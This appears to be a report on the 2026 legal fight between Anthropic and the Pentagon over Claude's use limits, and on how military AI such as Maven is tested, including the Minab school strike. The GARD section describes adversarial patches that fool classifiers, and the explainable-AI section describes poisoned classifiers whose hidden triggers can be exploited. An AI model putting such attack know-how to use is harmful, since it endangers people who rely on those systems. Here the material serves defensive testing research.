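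The department still has good reasons to want the clause. Elected officials and their appointees, not software companies, are accountable for military decisions. Without the clause, a force that uses four companies' models would also have to track four sets of rules, any of which a company might want to rewrite.

### What Anthropic refused

U.S. defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's policy for the department was looser than its commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department did not treat these bans as a security problem at the time, and it granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

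In fall 2025 Anthropic and the department began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department told the company to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. It also believed that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Better models could eventually be reliable enough for autonomous warfare, but they would also enable more surveillance that existing law does not address.

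The department objected mainly to giving a vendor a veto. According to the Northern District of California's March *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the department's position was that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told officials that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but no commander would want to depend on such a call during an operation.

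Michael also reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned another of the department's software vendors about Claude's use in a military operation. The court record does not show what the executive was worried about. Amodei told the department before the break that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation, and he said publicly that the company had never tried to limit its technology "in an ad hoc manner".

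Michael also raised a technical concern, writing that the department would be operating a "black box" controlled by a hostile party that might disable or alter Claude during a war. Anthropic answered that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and that the department and its contractors test each new version before approving it. The government produced no evidence against this and instead made a narrower claim, that Anthropic might build its own moral and policy judgments into a future version without telling anyone.

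A company's training choices can restrict a customer even where its contract does not. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that a commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Nobody showed that Anthropic had acted in bad faith. This kind of restriction is possible with every vendor, and the government conceded in court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model.

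### The ultimatum and the designations

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would let the department exclude it as a danger to national security systems. Or he might force Anthropic to provide Claude without limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

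Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the department and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. As worded, that ban would have covered a defense contractor that used Claude only to write advertisements.

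Michael signed a four-page memo on March 2, the next business day, and Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

Removing Claude would take time. Weeks later, the military was still using it, mainly through Maven, including in the war with Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*.

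### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth's determination relied on two statutes. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 to protect the department's most sensitive systems from sabotage. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., can hear challenges to orders under the second statute, so on March 9 Anthropic petitioned that court over it and sued separately in California over the first.

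The early rulings went in opposite directions. Lin blocked the government's actions on March 26. On April 8, the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during a war. MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* reported that the department reviewed its decision in early June and kept it.

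Lin's final ruling came on August 27. The D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals ruled on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct can create a risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Does the law require hostile or covert conduct? | Yes | No |
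| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes, the department had enough support for its finding |
| Did the government violate the Constitution? | Yes, by retaliating for speech and giving no prior hearing | No |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly all its claims | Anthropic lost, 2–1 |

Lin read § 3252 as aimed at covert acts such as hacking and planting code, and found that openly insisting on a contract term does not resemble them. She also found that the department had skipped required steps. The law requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures the department considered and why they would not work, but Hegseth sent six identical letters that discussed none. Department regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating with the company.

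On free speech, Lin relied largely on the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had complained in a memo that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not believe this, because the restrictions had been in place for two years without complaint and no document mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public. She also pointed out that the government was still working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had reportedly begun to use.

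Michael's "very close" email is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. It fits better with the claim that the restrictions themselves were the danger, because a new contract would have removed them. The D.C. Circuit accepted something like this claim. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the court found that the designation stemmed from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms and not from its speech.

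Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority took "manipulate" to mean only to skillfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny", which appears later in the definition, to mean only to decline to allow. On that reading, the law is concerned with "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). (CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court.) Both judges had stressed at the May hearing that AI is unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas said that a model "might not work in ways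 the government wants it to work".

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, concluding from the same list of verbs and from the law's history that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". At the hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of maliciousness, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Her dissent also warned that, under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department considers unreasonable poses not just a risk but "a certainty of manipulating" the product. A satellite company whose license limits who may see its images might then count as a risk, even if it states the limit openly.

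The text offers support for both sides. "Maliciously" modifies only one item in the list, which suggests that Congress required a bad motive only for that item. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage, and courts often read such a phrase as covering acts similar to those listed before it. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier 2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

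Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the department, thinks Lin made the opposite mistake. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

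### Why both rulings stand

The two courts reviewed different orders under laws with different definitions, and neither can overrule the other. Under their rulings, Anthropic remains shut out of the department's information systems, even when a contractor would supply Claude. But Hegseth's wider ban on commercial dealings has no legal force, and the government conceded that no statute supported it. Agencies also can't drop Claude on the basis of Trump's February order.

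The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile, because they give different explanations of the same officials' motives. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, partly because of that conflict. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, with the petition still pending, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings favoring the executive branch.

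In California, the government appealed Lin's temporary March order in April, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Her August judgment replaced that order, so the government would probably have to appeal the judgment to overturn her reasoning.

### What the other companies accepted

Other model makers accepted the "all lawful use" standard, according to Axios. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons, which sounds much like what Anthropic had asked for. But the published contract language allowed all lawful purposes, and it barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve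 each attack, so this promise adds little to existing rules, which the department can rewrite. OpenAI also said it would keep its own technical safeguards and involve staff with security clearances. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, but he was right that a vendor has little power to refuse under a contract that defers to department policy.

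Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, their employers' rival, at the D.C. Circuit. Unlike the Google employees of 2018, they did not persuade their employers to change course. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed in support of Anthropic.

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. By February 2026 the department had also announced plans to add ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

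Grok drew the most objections. In July 2025, days before the department announced xAI's award, the chatbot posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and blamed a faulty update. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth that September, asking how the company had won the contract and whether its model was reliable enough for military work. Around the new year, users got Grok to produce sexualized images of real people, some of whom appeared to be minors, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. During that scandal, Hegseth announced that Grok would join GenAI.mil.

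In the July episode, a vendor changed its model's behavior without its customers' knowledge, which is close to what Michael said he feared from Anthropic. The change happened on a public website, not on a military network, where the department would test a new version first. Still, xAI's acceptance of "any lawful use" does not prevent a bad update, because the clause governs only what the department may do with a model.

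## How well does military AI work, and how is it tested?

Military AI has done well on narrow tasks with clear scores, such as winning a simulated dogfight or finding bugs in software. There is much less public evidence on how well it helps choose targets in war, where nobody has a complete list of correct targets to check against and the military rarely publishes its errors. Many of the best-documented tests come from DARPA, and the fullest public record of AI in American combat concerns Maven, especially its use in the 2026 war with Iran.

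### Why testing is hard

Programmers can check the rules of conventional software one by one because they wrote them. A machine learning system picks up its behavior from examples, and it can fail in ways nobody predicted when its inputs are unlike those examples.

If a vehicle detector gets 3,000 test images right in a row, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1 in 1,000 (roughly three divided by the number of tests). But that holds only for images drawn from the same mix as the test set. Bad weather changes the mix, and so does an enemy who deliberately looks for the conditions in which the detector does worst, so a low average error rate offers little assurance against such an enemy.

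DARPA started a program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in 2019 to study attacks that deceive AI systems. An attacker who knows how an image classifier works can calculate which small changes to a picture will push it toward a wrong answer. Some changes are too faint for people to notice. Others are patterned patches that an attacker can print and stick on a truck. Patches are more practical in war because they don't require access to the camera or its data.

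GARD's researchers built a test bed, Armory, that runs many attacks against many defenses under the same conditions. They also released more than 1,000 photographs of 60 printed patches in public places, so engineers could test defenses on real scenes as well as edited images.

GARD ended in 2024 without producing a general defense, and nobody else has one either. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and two colleagues broke thirteen published defenses by designing a new attack for each, so surviving known attacks is weak evidence that a defense works. GARD's most useful products were probably its tools, which DARPA passed to the department's central AI office. A successor called SABER, announced in 2025, is building a red team (a group that plays the enemy) to attack AI-enabled battlefield systems under realistic conditions.

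### Do explanations improve people's judgment?

Users need to be able to notice when an AI system is wrong. DARPA's Explainable AI program, which ran from 2017 to 2021, aimed to help users understand, trust and manage AI systems (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). Its teams built models with a structure that people can follow, trained neural networks to produce explanations along with their answers, and probed finished "black box" models to create simpler approximations of them.

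The program tested its methods on about 12,700 people, 1,900 of them with a researcher guiding the session. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides by Turek, summarizes the results. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for the help to matter, and the effort of reading them could make performance worse. They were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. One funded team compared four combinations of explanations and found that none was clearly best.

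The slides do not give the size of these effects, and some of the findings concern preference or trust, which can rise without improving decisions. In a study by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare, researchers gave radiologists example images to explain how an algorithm detected collapsed lungs. The radiologists could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. Predicting the answer is useful for spotting an algorithm that behaves strangely, but a doctor or targeting officer also has to be right about the patient or the target.

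Explanation methods also helped engineers improve classifiers and find flaws in them. One technique, which checks whether a classifier is using the same kind of visual evidence it relied on in training, raised accuracy on similar-looking aircraft from 87.5% to 88.9%. Another tool helped people find "poisoned" classifiers, which an attacker has trained to fail when a hidden trigger appears. As of September 2020, a person with the tool did better than the automated detectors alone. The work also showed that an approximate version of the trigger is enough to make the classifier fail, so an enemy who didn't plant the backdoor could still exploit it.

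### From simulated dogfights to real aircraft

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program tested whether pilots could come to trust AI with air combat, a fast and dangerous job. In August 2020, eight teams entered AI pilots in a tournament of simulated dogfights. The winner, built by a small company called Heron Systems, then fought an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot in five simulated dogfights using only guns, and won all five. The contest favored the software, which always knew its opponent's exact position. The software also made head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision.

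The program then moved to the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software could fly it. AI agents first flew it in December 2022. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights up to September 2023. During this period, the jet also flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but never had to take over during the dogfights. DARPA did not reveal who won, so there is much better public evidence of the AI's safe flying than of its fighting skill.

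Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A in May 2024 and told the Associated Press that he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons. One flight seems too little evidence for that much trust. The dogfights tested maneuvering against an aircraft already identified as the opponent, so they did not test whether the AI could identify another aircraft, which is the first step in deciding whether to fire in war.

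DARPA's follow-on program, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, works on fights between groups of aircraft at ranges where pilots cannot see each other. Such fights are closer to modern air combat, and harder to simulate, because each side has only partial and uncertain sensor data. The Air Force is also developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside its fighters. General Atomics' prototype first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's in October. Software flies the jets while a person assigns their tasks, and the Air Force has said that people will decide when to use weapons.

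### Tests with an answer key

In the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA avoided one of the main problems in testing AI by planting flaws itself in widely used open-source programs. Seven teams' automated systems then tried to find and patch them. At the final in August 2025, the systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws, by DARPA's corrected count, and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that DARPA had not planted. Each task cost about $152 on average. Team Atlanta, a group of university and company researchers, won the $4 million first prize.

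DARPA knew which flaws it had planted, so it could measure what the systems missed as well as what they found. Finding 18 real flaws is impressive, but nobody knows how many others were in the code. The systems relied on AI models from mid-2025, so today's models could probably score much higher. DARPA and a federal health research agency offered another $1.4 million to teams that got their systems used on critical software.

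Ethical judgments have no such answer key. In his slides, Turek proposes asking a group of trusted human decision-makers to respond to the same scenarios as the AI and measuring how closely their responses match the AI's. In his example, one decision-maker gets an alignment score of 0.83 and another gets 0.1. A high score would mean only that the AI decides as the chosen people do, so the choice of people matters a great deal. DARPA began developing the idea in 2022 through In the Moment, a program on decisions such as which casualties to treat first.

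In late 2024 DARPA hired seven teams for a related program, ASIMOV, which is developing benchmarks to test whether an autonomous system can follow military ethical standards. The benchmarks are meant to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready a system is to handle it. ASIMOV does not build or certify weapons. One contractor, CoVar, proposed representing scenarios and a commander's intent as networks of linked facts that both people and software can read.

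### Maven's early years

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. People labeled vehicles, buildings and other objects in old footage, engineers trained image-recognition software on the labels, and the software then marked similar objects in new footage.

The military soon used Maven in combat. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that on the night of the 2019 raid on Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men. The survivor, Barakat, lost an arm. He said that he and his two friends were farm laborers going home from work. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

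If Barakat's account is right, Maven's detection of a vehicle was accurate but still led to the deaths of the wrong people. The system could not show the commander who was inside the vehicle.

Shabibi's companion article for Airwars, *Maven's dawn* (2026), looked at early use in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after the military began using AI there. This counts against the claim that AI made strikes more careful, but it doesn't show that the AI caused the increase, because the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

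Accuracy figures are scarce and old. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since then, but that drop shows how badly a detector can perform when conditions change. A Ukrainian drone developer told the paper that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

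### What the Maven Smart System does

The military later combined Maven's image recognition with many other sources of intelligence in the Maven Smart System. According to Vincent, use of the system grew quickly in 2026, after Pentagon leaders ordered the central AI office to make it a formal "program of record". That status normally gives a program its own place in the budget and a longer-term plan for buying and supporting it.

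A simplified example shows where people come in. Suppose the military is looking for a mobile missile launcher.

1. The system collects satellite images, drone video, radar data and intelligence reports, and image-recognition software marks objects that look like launchers.
2. It puts the detections on a map alongside existing records about the site. A language model can summarize the material and point out places of interest.
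3. An analyst checks the evidence and decides whether to propose the launcher as a target. Other staff consider the risk to civilians and whether a strike would be legal.
4. The software ranks targets and suggests which aircraft or missile could hit each one.
5. A commander approves or rejects the strike, and a crew carries it out.

During the Iran war, Anthropic's Claude was the language model that added a "reasoning layer" to Maven, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, an analysis by Air Force officer Patricia Brennan. Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*.

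Maven does not select targets by itself, as Pentagon officials stress, but it influences which sites analysts look at, in what order and with what evidence.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Senior officials said American forces used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days.

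The first day's total works out to one target every 86 seconds, but reviewers could have had longer than that for each one, because many people can review targets at the same time. Ten teams each handling one target at a time would have about 14 minutes per target, and 200 teams would have nearly five hours. Planners can also prepare files on fixed sites, such as bases, long before a war. To work out the real review time, an outsider would need to know how many people checked the targets, when they did it and for how long.

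Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators' windows for review were "exceedingly small" and that this would lead to mistakes. He may be right, but the strike rate doesn't show how much time operators had. Preparing targets early also carries a risk, since a building's use may change before the missile arrives.

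The clearest evidence of success concerns speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, which ran the campaign, said that AI cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Lieutenant General Michael Conley of Air Force Special Operations Command said that warnings which once took 20 or 30 minutes to reach a cockpit now took two or three seconds, according to the Washington Institute. Faster warnings could well save a crew's life. Neither figure measures how often the information was correct.

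Striking targets quickly did not settle the war either. By July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in late November. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the number of targets struck with progress toward victory.

### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and 95 wounded. Other counts range from 156 to more than 170. An official told NPR that a preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). In public, the military has said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base.

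Press accounts, mostly citing unnamed officials, blame old intelligence. Military databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility although it was operating as a school, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The New York Times reported that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, even though Trump made it one of the war's main targets. That low priority might explain why some records were out of date.

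Three sources told CNN that the target-development software had alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored the alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Some reports also cite over-reliance on AI. These explanations are compatible, because people who trust a system's target list may see less reason to check an old record.

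Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. If CNN's sources are right, the alerts worked and people overrode them, which partly supports the company. But someone also decided that targets could move forward with unresolved warnings. A system that blocked the target until a named officer had checked a recent image would have been slower but might have saved the school.

This kind of disaster can also happen without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He thinks AI can lead to the same error faster if it simply copies the existing process.

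The Pentagon had not published its findings on the Iran school strike as of November 26. It opened a formal investigation in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. The military delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. Lawmakers demanded the findings on July 13, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

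In the meantime, Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of updates to Maven, which can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more public information and must follow stricter procedures for refreshing old targets. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so a bad record stays there until a person fixes it.

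### Could testing have caught the error?

GARD's methods would probably not have helped at Minab, because nobody had disguised the school to fool a classifier. According to press accounts, the mistake was in a record. The dogfight tests and the search for software bugs are even less relevant to that case.

Explainable AI might have helped more, since a display showing the age and source of each record might have made an officer hesitate. But the reported alerts already gave much of that information. DARPA's studies found that explanations are most useful when the AI is wrong, but also that they take effort to read. People rushing through a long target list have little time for that.

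The AI Cyber Challenge suggests a more useful test. Before a war, testers could plant known errors in a copy of the target database, such as a school listed as a barracks or a clinic missing from the map. They could then run the real staff and software through a simulated first day of war at several speeds and count the errors that got through. This would show whether the alerts work and whether people ignore them under pressure. The commanders who set the pace would have to take part because, by CNN's account, the decisive failure was a choice to skip the check. Testers could use the findings from Minab to help decide which errors to plant first.
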